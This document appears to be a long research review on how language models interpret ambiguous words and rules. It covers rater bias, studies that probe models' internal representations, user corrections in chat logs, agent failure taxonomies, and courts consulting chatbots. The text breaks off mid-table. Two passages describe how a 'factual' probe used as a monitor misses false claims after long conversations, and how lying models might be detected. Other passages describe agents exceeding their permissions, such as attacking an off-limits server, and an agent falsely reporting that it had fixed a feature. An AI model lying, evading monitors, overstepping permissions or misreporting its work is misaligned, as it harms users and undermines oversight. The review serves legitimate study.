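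More information would not settle every dispute. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared toxicity ratings with the raters' identities and beliefs. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A platform that averages such ratings, or hires most of its raters from one group, is also deciding how much each group's view counts.

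Commercial systems also differ in what they classify as hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups to seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective API. The same sentence often received very different hate-speech scores, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others. Artificial sentences allow a controlled comparison, but they leave out the speaker and the conversation, which a reader would need to recognise a reclaimed slur.

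### Separating the wording from other causes

Agreement among models can also be misleading, because people may still disagree. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 difficult legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were generally in line with people's but varied much less. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in 94% of pairings. A panel of models would have shown little of the disagreement among people about what "reasonable" means. Shared training text is a plausible cause of the models' similar answers, as it is of the errors that DeepSeek and GPT-6 Astra both made on Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies.

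The answer format can also create disagreement. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values they preferred, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were one of these two. When a case depends on missing facts, two models that would both answer "depends" may give opposite answers if they must choose yes or no. In the insurance test, people could say that they couldn't decide, but the models had to choose. Zhang and colleagues gave their judges an "ambiguous" option, but counted those answers with the violations.

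Simple controls would help separate these causes. Suppose a panel splits on 40% of posts under a rule against "harmful" content. The researcher could first give the panel a rule that needs almost no interpretation, such as a ban on posts containing a telephone number. If the panel splits on 5% of posts under that rule, careless judging probably explains little of the 40%. The researcher could then tell every judge that "harmful" includes damage to someone's reputation. If the splits over the tenants' posts about their landlord disappear, the wording was the likely cause. If they remain, the judges may still disagree about how much damage is too much, and the panel should include tenants and landlords as well as models.

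## Studies of the model's internal representations

When Cai and colleagues gave ChatGPT a sentence about a post in an accountancy firm, it became more likely to associate "post" with a job. They couldn't tell from its replies what had changed inside the model. With open models, researchers can examine the numbers the model computes for each word before it answers. These numbers may help them tell whether a wrong answer began with a misread word or with a later step.

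### How a word becomes a list of numbers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each one. At this point "bank" has the same list in a message about fishing as in one about loans. The lists then pass through a series of layers, 12 in the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019) and 64 in Qwen2.5-32B (2024). Each layer adjusts a token's list using information from the tokens before it, so "bank" ends up with different numbers after "the muddy river" than after "pay the cheque into the". The model computes its next word from the last layer's list.

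The list at a given layer is the token's representation. GEODIST, the method that compared British and American usage, gave each word one list per region, but a language model makes a new list each time the word occurs. The models in these experiments process text from left to right, so a word's representation can't reflect the text after it.

Researchers often compare two lists of numbers by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

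Researchers can find a direction that tracks a concept such as "factual" by averaging the lists for many true statements, doing the same for false ones, and subtracting the second average from the first. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. The difference is (2, 0), so only the first number matters, and a new statement with the list (2.8, 5) is classified as true because 2.8 is closer to 3 than to 1. A classifier like this, trained on a model's representations, is called a probe.

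### A "factual" direction that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether such a direction keeps its meaning. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model from 2025. They gave it yes-or-no questions with each answer filled in, and recorded its representation of the word "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a probe to separate true answers from false ones, using generic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

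Lampinen and colleagues' first probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The probe might have been tracking the answer that the model was expected to give. They therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by what was true, to the probe's training data so that the new direction would work in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

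They tested the new direction on two longer conversations. In one, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each conversation, false answers about its topic scored as more factual than true ones, but the scores for generic questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own accuracy changed in a similar way:

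| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers inserted the text of both conversations as if Gemma had written it. The changes were similar when Gemma took part in the consciousness conversation itself. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. When the researchers added to the chakras conversation an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the scores moved partway back.

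Lampinen and colleagues think these changes reflect the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it knows or believes. The rapid switching during the argument supports this, though they haven't identified the mechanism and tested only a few conversations. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. The researchers reproduced the opposite-day result in Qwen3 14B, but they couldn't test that model further because it answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even with no conversation.

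The relationship between the direction and the truth changed, which matters to anyone who uses a direction to find out how a model interprets something. This change does not show that "qualia" or "chakra" took on a new sense, because a model can change its answer to "Do you experience qualia?" while every word in the question keeps its meaning.

### What a fixed monitor would miss

A company might fit a "factual" direction on short questions and set an alarm for any reply that scores as false. After the chakras conversation, false claims about chakras could score as true without triggering it. Testing the monitor with questions about sound in a vacuum wouldn't reveal the fault, because the direction still worked on those.

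Controlling a model through a fixed direction can fail in the same way. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. The same intervention pushed it towards "no" after the chakras conversation but kept its usual effect after the consciousness conversation, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

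Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, told Llama 3.1 8B either to be honest or to lie about simple facts, and found the true–false direction separately for each instruction. The two directions were nearly parallel in the earlier layers where they could be identified. They began to separate from about layer 9 and were almost opposite by the later layers. The model seems to represent the fact first and then change it to fit the instruction, so a monitor might do better if it probed an earlier layer where the fact can be detected before the reversal.

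This would not have helped with Gemma's long conversations, because the reversal was already present at the first layers where the direction worked reliably, about a third of the way through the model. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so it is unclear which pattern is more common.

Yang, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how representations change across layers. Their classifier distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was 77% on instructions that weren't in its training data, and 68% when they trained it on explicit instructions to lie and tested it on role-play, such as a salesperson trying to earn commission. That is well above chance, but a monitor with 68% accuracy would make many errors.

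### Whether relations between words stay consistent

A word's representation could move while its relations to other words stay the same, much as turning a map moves every town on it. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, argue that concepts are stable in this sense. They tested 23 models with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, none of which had received the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

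Researchers put about 1,000 English words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that asked about things such as feelings or sensory properties. They subtracted each word's neutral representation from its representation in another prompt to measure how far and in which direction the prompt moved it. The prompts moved different words in different directions. The most important direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation, whereas it would have accounted for nearly all the movement if a prompt had moved every word the same way.

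The movements followed two patterns, though. Concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The correlations were modest, with absolute values of 0.21 to 0.41 for the first pattern and 0.22 to 0.32 for the second.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether different models share this structure. They predicted how a word such as "grief" would move in Llama 3.1 8B by finding which other words moved like it in Qwen2.5 7B, then taking a weighted average of those words' movements in Llama. These predictions were consistently better than ones made with shuffled weights. The pattern of similarities between words also matched closely for most pairs of models they compared, scoring above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

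Most of this evidence comes from comparing two models on the same prompts, so it doesn't show that the relations stay the same within one model when the prompt changes. If a question about feelings made "grief" more similar to "music" in both Llama and Qwen, the models would still match each other. Lampinen and colleagues studied one chat model over the course of a conversation, so the two papers measure different things and their results don't conflict.

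The findings would conflict if Hu and colleagues' conclusion applied to long conversations. In Gemma, true answers to generic questions stayed on the "factual" side while true answers about chakras moved to the other side, so their relation to each other must have changed. Rotating all the representations together can't explain this, because it would stop a fixed direction from working but preserve every relation. A direct test would measure how similar one chat model's representations of "healing", "medicine" and "prayer" are to each other before and after the chakras conversation.

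### Ambiguous words with different predictions

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied how three models represent words such as "bank" and "mouse". They used 156 to 167 sentence pairs per model for words with unrelated senses and 86 to 94 for words with related senses. At each layer, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a word's representations in the two sentences. The table gives the mean distances for unrelated senses in GPT-2 and the medians in the other two models.

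| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B (64 layers) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to see which next word that layer would predict. In all three models, the predictions for the two sentences differed more in later layers. In GPT-2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, averaged 2.1 in early layers, 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late layers.

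Scott and colleagues conclude that the representations converge while the predictions diverge, but the convergence is only partial. The distance between representations was smaller in late layers than in middle layers, but compared with early layers it was about the same in Llama and larger in the other two models. The researchers had also kept only pairs that led to clearly different predictions. Their results therefore show that cosine distance is a poor guide to how differently a model will continue two sentences, but not that nearly identical representations produced different continuations.

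To see which layers determined the output, they inserted a word's representation from one sentence into the other and compared the ten most likely next words with those for the first sentence. For unrelated senses, the overlap was 23–34% after swaps in early layers, 66–79% in middle layers and 95–97% in late layers. The late-layer overlap is not very surprising, because a model computes its next word from the final representation, so swapping that one must transfer the whole prediction. The middle-layer overlap is more informative because it shows that much of the difference was already present many layers before the output.

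The test sentences have a more serious problem. According to the paper's method, the distances come from the ambiguous word itself, but these models can't use later words. In the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the text is identical up to "pen", so the representations of "pen" must be identical at every layer. Similarly, in "The bank of the river was muddy", the model has not reached "river" when it processes "bank".

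Some of the measured distance must therefore come from other differences in how the sentences begin. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama's middle layers, the median distance was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the ambiguous words. Word order alone therefore cannot explain the distances, but the rest could still come from something other than choosing a sense. Putting the clue before the word, as in "the muddy river bank", would avoid the problem.

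### Made-up words with controlled ambiguity

Natural words differ in frequency, number of senses and much else, so in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) controlled the ambiguity by creating it themselves. They merged "marmelade" (the spelling in their recipe data) and "structure" into "structalade", which is ambiguous because its two meanings are unrelated. They merged "mango" and "papaya" into "papango", which works more like "fruit" and leaves open which one the writer means. They made 50 words of each kind for a collection of recipes and another 50 of each for a collection of children's stories, then trained small six-layer versions of GPT-2 from scratch on the altered text.

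When the new words completely replaced the old ones, the models predicted the next word more accurately, largely because the vocabulary was smaller. When the new words replaced only half of the old uses, overall accuracy didn't change significantly. But in both versions, the models did worse on passages containing words formed by merging unrelated words than on passages without any merged words or their components. Those passages may also have been harder for other reasons.

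The study of internal representations used the models trained on text with half of the uses replaced. It compared "This is another structalade, like the other one" with a version ending in "like the other marmelade", recording the representation at the end of each sentence after every layer. It then measured how much closer the second version was to a sentence that used "marmelade" throughout, did the same for "structure", and averaged the two changes. In an invented example, if the similarities rise from 0.70 to 0.80 and from 0.60 to 0.66, the average shift is 0.08.

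Words made by merging unrelated words shifted towards the relevant meaning in the middle layers, while words like "papango" hardly shifted. The paper plots the size of these shifts but doesn't give numbers. When the context gave no clue to the meaning, the merged words leaned towards whichever original word was more common in the training text, as the use-based account of meaning would predict for a default reading.

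Regneri and colleagues suggest that a model may leave "papango" unspecified if the choice between mango and papaya makes no difference to what follows. But they acknowledge that the two fruits may be too similar for the measure to detect a change. If the "papango" sentence already has a similarity of 0.97 with both fruits, that similarity can rise by at most 0.03. The result for "structalade" could also have another explanation. Adding "marmelade" to a sentence could make its representation more like that of another sentence about marmalade, even if the model never resolved the meaning of "structalade".

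### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that information is present in a representation, not that the model uses it. Lampinen and colleagues took their main measurements after the answer was already in the text, so they couldn't test whether the "factual" direction had affected that answer. To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information in the representation and see whether the output changes.

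The cause of a change in a model's representations can be hard to identify. Yang, Chan and colleagues copied activity from a run in which the model lied into one in which it answered honestly, a few components at a time. Copying activity from a handful of components both changed the answer and rotated the "factual" direction, while copying it from randomly chosen components did almost nothing. They conclude that the rotation and the lie share a cause, not that one produces the other.

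A probe can fail even when the model contains the relevant information. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a method for finding a truth direction without labels showing which answers are true. After long conversations, it often did worse than chance, even on generic facts. The method was at fault, because Gemma still answered 95% of those questions correctly and the probe trained with labels still separated true answers from false ones. A probe that is wrong every time has also found the relevant information, but with the labels reversed.

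Cosine distance has a similar limitation. Two senses of "bank" can have representations that are close together overall but differ reliably in a few numbers, which a trained probe could detect. Scott and colleagues didn't train a probe, and they acknowledge that the distances they measured don't show whether one could separate the senses.

### Little evidence on dialects

Very little published research compares how a model represents the same concept in different dialects. The closest study is *The Dialect Tax* (2026), which tested nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It compared the models' representations of whole texts in standard American English with those of altered versions, including dialect, translation and added noise. All the altered versions followed a similar pattern. Their representations differed from those of the standard text at the input, became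 much more similar in the middle layers and diverged again near the output.

But African American English lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points on one benchmark, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for noise and translation. So similar overall representations didn't guarantee similar performance. The comparison used whole texts, so it can't show whether the models misread any particular word.

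Research on different languages gives some indication of how models might handle dialects. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar representations in the middle layers. But *Double Trouble* (2026) found that training a model on a second language changed where it placed English concepts, with the largest differences in the middle layers on average. Neither result removes the need to test dialects directly, because dialects share far more vocabulary than languages do. This overlap may make it harder for a model to separate the meanings that a word like "bonnet" has in different dialects.

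In such an experiment, a researcher could train a probe on sentences where an earlier clue makes clear whether "bonnet" means a hat or part of a car. They would need to check that the probe worked on equally clear sentences in British and American English, since a probe that works in one setting can fail in another. They could then apply the probe to the Leeds mechanic's message. If it indicated the car part but the model still recommended a milliner, the mistake probably arose after the model had interpreted the word.

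## Evidence from deployed systems

Researchers chose the test questions in the experiments described so far, so the results don't measure how often the same problems arise in ordinary use. Conversation logs, failure reports and case studies come closer to that, but they are harder to interpret because several things differ between cases and there is usually no record of what the user meant.

### How often users correct a chatbot

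In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied grounding, the work people do in conversation to establish that they understand each other. They compared English conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, both of which ran on OpenAI models, with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant.

GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn. A repair corrects a misunderstanding, as in "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", while a reformulation makes the same request in other words. The table gives each act as a share of that speaker's turns.

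| Act | Assistant is a model | Assistant is a person |
|---|---|---|
| User repairs | 18% | 3% |
| User reformulates | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper may have swapped the 18% and the 5%, because it also reports that repairs were less common than restarts, which made up 10.7% of WildChat sessions. A restart is a new session that the user begins by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. Either way, the two acts together make up 23% of users' turns with a model and 7% with a person.

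Shaikh and colleagues report in their abstract that models were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users. People who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns, though they asked far more follow-up questions than the models did. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the model, but only 1.7 times as many as a human assistant. The researchers acknowledge that direct comparison is difficult because the tasks also differed.

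In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was a repair, reformulation or restart was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% straight after another such turn. This may be because early misunderstandings cause later ones, but also because some requests are difficult throughout.

Some repairs follow a wrong guess rather than a misreading. If the user never mentioned JavaScript, for example, the model had to guess the programming language. Laban and colleagues cite a 2024 log analysis by Herlihy and colleagues as confirmation that users often leave instructions underspecified. Users have no reason to mention a correct guess, so corrections alone can't show what share of guesses are wrong.

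Shaikh and colleagues also trained a small model to predict, from a request alone, what kind of turn the user would take next. It scored 0.61, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. They used its most confident correct predictions to select 1,740 real requests, such as "I need to remove a heart". They then tested seven models from 2025 or earlier on these requests, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the users' behaviour suggested that a question was needed, the models asked the expected kind of question only 2.22% of the time.

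That standard is debatable. One request was "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people would prefer a list of causes to a question about their symptoms. They might add details after reading the list, but that doesn't mean the model should have asked for them first.

### Corrections to agents

An agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions, such as running commands or shopping on a website. Users seem to object often to what agents do. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a finding that developers push back against a coding agent's output in 41% of turns. It also analyzed 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted. Human reviewers found that 93% of the episodes they checked were genuine, but this doesn't show how many the method missed.

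Pushback includes much more than complaints about misreading. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, an agent said it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken. The agent may have understood the request but failed to carry it out. In another, a user asked the agent to update a README, the file that describes a software project, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word, presumably because they thought it was already clear.

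Users sometimes correct an agent about a preference they had not stated. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and named a brand only when they saw the agent about to choose a different one. The first request didn't mention a brand, so the agent had not misread a word, and some of these users may not have thought about the brand until then.

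### How researchers classify agents' failures

Researchers have tried to separate misreadings from other failures by sorting failed runs into categories. In MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, a little over 40% of failures fell under specification and system design. That figure doesn't measure how many failures were caused by unclear instructions, because the largest group in the category was agents repeating steps they had already completed, and another was agents disobeying a task specification that may have been clear.

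In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) separated these problems more carefully. For each of 170 failed runs, they found the earliest failure from which the agent never recovered and gave it one of nine labels. The table shows the four labels most relevant here, as percentages of the failed runs in each group.

| Label | Simulated retail customers | Cloud-service incidents | Web and file tasks | Earlier collections |
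|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's intent underspecified | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| User's goal misinterpreted | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Instruction or plan not followed | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Output of a tool misinterpreted | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |

Over all 170 runs, these percentages correspond to about 21 failures from missing information, 13 from a misinterpreted goal and 41 from not following an instruction or plan. Only the second column comes from an agent built for production work, which diagnosed recurring faults in cloud services. That agent never misinterpreted the goal, but it had a written troubleshooting guide for each kind of incident. In the retail test, a language model played the customer, so the high figure for missing information may partly be due to how that model behaved.

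Three annotators agreed closely on a sample of 30 runs, with an average kappa of 0.89, but the label for misinterpreted goals is somewhat unclear. Barke and colleagues define it as misinterpreting the user's goal or constraints, but elsewhere they describe it as forming "the wrong plan from the correct intent". An agent that fits the second description understood the user but planned badly. The annotators may therefore have consistently applied the label to bad planning as well as misreadings.

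Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) found a different pattern in a larger study, *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, which collected 1,196 failures from 229 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. They placed 77.3% of the failures in the stage where the agent carries out its plan, and no more than 11% in the stages of interpreting the goal and writing the final answer combined. The most common type of failure, at 26.3%, was a fault in an outside tool or service.

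Their coding rule may undercount misreadings. Annotators assigned each failure to the stage where it began if they had evidence of that, and otherwise to the stage where it first became visible. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out "old" files, meaning files from a finished project, and the agent deletes everything more than a year old. If the agent never wrote down how it interpreted "old", the delete command is the first visible sign of the misreading, so annotators would classify the failure as one of execution.

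Developers are also more likely to report a crash than a reply that answers the wrong question. Li and colleagues warn that their counts may reflect what people can observe and report. The categories were hard to apply at first, and agreement between annotators in a pilot was low, with a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4. After the team revised the rules, a second annotator who couldn't see the earlier labels reached a kappa of 0.69 when labeling the stage of GitHub failures.

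Two labels can also describe the same behaviour. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) gives an example from another taxonomy, TRAIL, in which a model was supposed to use a search tool but answered from its own knowledge. The annotations label this as both "goal deviation", a planning error, and "instruction non-compliance", a reasoning error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because the causes can interact. Percentages from such a scheme can't be compared directly with those from *AgentRx*, where each run has one label.

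The share of failures blamed on instructions also depends on whether researchers classify failures by where they appeared or by what would have prevented them. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) traces the most common failures in its agent runs, such as skipping verification or using the wrong output format, to system prompts that didn't specify what the agent should do. Li and colleagues might classify many of the same failures as execution errors. But the classification in *Semantic Feature Analysis* was meant to support the paper's own method for resolving ambiguity in prompts. An agent may also skip verification when the prompt requires it, so confirming the cause would require adding the missing instruction and running the task again.

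### When an agent exceeds its authority

The difference between misreading an instruction and not following it matters most when an agent does something it had no permission to do. Suppose a company tells an agent to test "our servers" for weaknesses, and the agent attacks a server that the company rents from a supplier. The agent may have thought "our servers" included the rented one, in which case a list of permitted addresses might have prevented the attack. If the agent had already noted that the server was off limits, a clearer definition would probably not have helped.

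An outsider can tell these two kinds of failure apart only if the published account includes the exact instruction and what the agent wrote before it acted. Even then, the agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced the action. Companies decide which incidents to publish and how much of the instruction to include, so readers can't determine from published incidents how often either kind of failure occurs.

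### "Sex acts" in an Iowa school library

In 2023, Iowa banned school library books that depict "sex acts", and the Mason City school district used ChatGPT to help it comply. According to the district, staff first listed books that people had often challenged over sexual content, then asked ChatGPT whether each one contained a description or depiction of a sex act. They withdrew a book if the answer was yes. The district removed 19 books, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this as screening the entire catalogue, which is broader than the process the district described.

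The magazine *Popular Science* later gave ChatGPT the 19 titles and asked which contained "explicit or sexual scenes". This time ChatGPT classed only four of them as having explicit or sexual content. It described the others as having mature themes, with little or no explicit content.

The two results don't show that ChatGPT changed its reading of "sex act", because the second question didn't use the phrase. A book can describe a sex act briefly without being explicit. The magazine also asked about all the books together, and ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the difference.

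The district's question also left out the definition of "sex act." The Iowa law refers to a list in the state's criminal code, so the phrase had a local meaning, like "Trademarks" in Wu and Xiao's contract. Because the question gave only a title, ChatGPT had to rely on what it had learned about the book. A wrong answer could therefore come from misunderstanding the phrase or from not knowing what happens in the novel.

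### Judges who asked about ordinary meaning

In May 2024, a federal appeals court decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. James Snell, a landscaper whose insurance covered "landscaping", had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden, and a child was injured on it. In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom described asking ChatGPT first for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then about the trampoline. ChatGPT defined landscaping as altering the visible features of an outdoor area for aesthetic or practical purposes, and said the trampoline could count.

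The court ruled against Snell because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, so the chatbot's answer did not decide the case. Newsom presented the exchange as a reason to consider using chatbots alongside dictionaries.

Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon*, decided in September 2024. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery, and the sentencing rules add to the penalty if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The 30 replies differed in length and wording, but he found a common core, the use of physical force or a device to limit a person's movement. He thought the small differences made the models more like ordinary speakers, who wouldn't all use the same words either. The court upheld the longer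 sentence because its earlier decisions required it.

Asking ten times is better than asking once, but it can still miss an uncommon reading. A reading that a model gives in 5% of its replies has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten replies (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Newsom also didn't test other wordings, and changing the wording often changed the verdict in the controlled test on insurance disputes.

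A shared definition may also leave the legal question open. The cashier could have moved, but only at the risk of being shot. Two people who agree that "physically restrained" means having one's movement limited by physical force could still disagree about whether pointing a gun is enough. So 30 similar definitions don't show that the models would have agreed about the cashier. In *Snell*, by contrast, Newsom asked the models about the trampoline itself.

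In both cases, a judge published the questions and answers, so other people could check them. Someone who consults a chatbot privately about a contract or job application usually leaves no record that others can check.

### Misreadings that nobody reports

*Feedback by Design* (2026) reports interviews with 16 chatbot users, ten of whom complained that the system gradually lost track of the original goal. When a conversation went wrong, inexperienced users were especially likely to abandon it, and some said they hadn't known they could give feedback. The group was small, but this behaviour would be hard to detect in a log, because a user who gives up leaves no correction and an abandoned conversation can look the same as a successful one.

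Users who don't notice a misreading don't correct it, so comparing correction rates between dialect groups could be seriously misleading, even if logs recorded people's dialects, which they rarely do. In an invented example, a model misreads 20% of requests from dialect speakers and 10% of requests from speakers of the standard variety. The dialect speakers correct only a quarter of the misreadings, because many have learned to expect poor answers and leave, while the standard speakers correct four fifths. The log then shows corrections after 5% of the dialect speakers' requests and 8% of the standard speakers', so the model appears to work better for the dialect speakers even though it misreads them twice as often.

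To find the true rates, researchers would have to ask a random sample of users from each group, including those who never complained, what they had meant. They would need to ask soon after the conversation, while users still remembered, and show them the model's reply so they could compare it with what they wanted.

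## Methods for reducing unwanted variation, and how well they work

A company whose assistant misreads requests can change the prompt, the written rules, how readily the assistant asks questions, or the model itself. Some tests of these remedies measured whether the results came closer to what the writer wanted, while others measured only whether the results became more like one another. The simplest remedy is to supply a missing definition, which corrected most of the errors on Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies but works only if somebody has written the definition down.

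### Choosing what a prompt should state

Yang, Shi and colleagues found that models often miss requirements that a prompt omits, and also miss some when a prompt states too many, so they tested software that searches for a better prompt. They started with 60 prompts, each stating 19 of a task's 20 requirements, and ran them on Llama 3.3 70B.

Two existing tools, OpenAI's prompt optimiser and COPRO, slightly improved code explanations and product descriptions but made travel advice slightly worse. OpenAI's tool rewrites a prompt without testing the new version, and it more than doubled the length of the prompts. COPRO writes new versions, runs them and keeps those whose answers a judging model rates highly.

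Yang, Shi and colleagues' own "requirement-aware" methods score a prompt by how many of the 20 requirements its answers meet, including any that the prompt doesn't state. COPRO-R is COPRO with this score. The other method searches for the best combination of requirements to state in the prompt. Even 19 requirements allow more than 500,000 combinations, so it uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new combination based on earlier results. Each method could try nine prompts. The table shows the share of requirements met.

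| Prompt | Code explanations | Travel advice | Product descriptions | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% | 315 |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% | 279 |
| Bayesian search | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 168 |

COPRO-R gained 5.8 points on average and the Bayesian search 3.8; the paper's headline figure of 4.8 is the mean of the two. Only the Bayesian search made prompts much shorter, by 43% according to the paper's summary and 47% according to its table. Neither method gained a full point on travel advice. On a website-building prompt that developers had shared online, COPRO-R raised the score from 44.1% to 53.5%. The Bayesian search reached 47.4%, less than the 50.4% from OpenAI's ordinary tool, but its prompt was far shorter.

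The Bayesian search dropped 77% of the format requirements from the prompt, compared with 53% of requirements overall. This makes sense because models often meet format requirements without being told to. But when developers updated the model, compliance was nearly twice as likely to get much worse for requirements the prompt left unstated. A short prompt tuned to one model may therefore be less stable on the next. Yang, Shi and colleagues recommend continuously checking every requirement, stated or not, and choosing again which ones to state when the model changes.

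Each requirement needs an automatic checker, and somebody has to confirm that the checker is right. The search counts all requirements equally, so it might drop a visa reminder to make the itinerary easier to skim. It also can't help with requirements nobody has listed.

### Telling judges how to interpret a rule

He and colleagues tested two remedies for disagreement about written rules, both modelled on legal practice. In one, they left the rule unchanged and told every judging model how to interpret it, using 12 strategies adapted from *Reading Law*, a book by the American judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. For example, "narrow" means applying the ordinary meaning of the words without considering their purpose, "negative implication" means treating a list as complete, and "surplus meaning" means assuming that no word is redundant.

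Five models judged 5,000 conversations under the five rules they had disagreed on most. The table shows the average interpreter entropy, which is 0 when all five models agree and 0.97 when they split 3–2.

| Rule | No strategy | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
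| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (omitted case) |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (two strategies) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

Most strategies helped, but the best one depended on the rule. The negative implication strategy produced the most agreement on the equality rule and the least on the assumptions rule. The surplus meaning strategy lowered entropy for all five rules, from an average of 0.67 to 0.52. Even with the best strategy for the equality rule, average entropy was 0.55, which means that judges still disagreed in at least 57% of the conversations.

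A strategy can also change the verdict, because narrow and broad readings of the same rule sometimes lead to opposite answers. If a developer picks the strategy that produces the most agreement, the judges may agree on a reading the drafters never intended.

### Rewriting a rule until its interpreters agree

He and colleagues' other remedy changes the rule itself. The simpler version works as follows:

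1. One model, Qwen2.5 32B, judges each conversation 12 times, using a different strategy each time, and so plays 12 interpreters.
2. The researchers collect conversations on which the 12 verdicts split almost evenly.
3. A smaller model sees the rule with three of these conversations and writes ten new versions of the rule.
4. The 12 interpreters apply each version to a separate set of difficult conversations, and the software keeps the version with the lowest entropy.
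5. The process repeats for up to ten rounds and stops when entropy falls by less than 0.01.

In the other version, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The reward was based 80% on agreement among the interpreters and 20% on similarity to the original text.

He and colleagues tested the results on 5,000 new conversations. The table shows the revisions they selected, which all came from a model trained on the five rules together.

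| Rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
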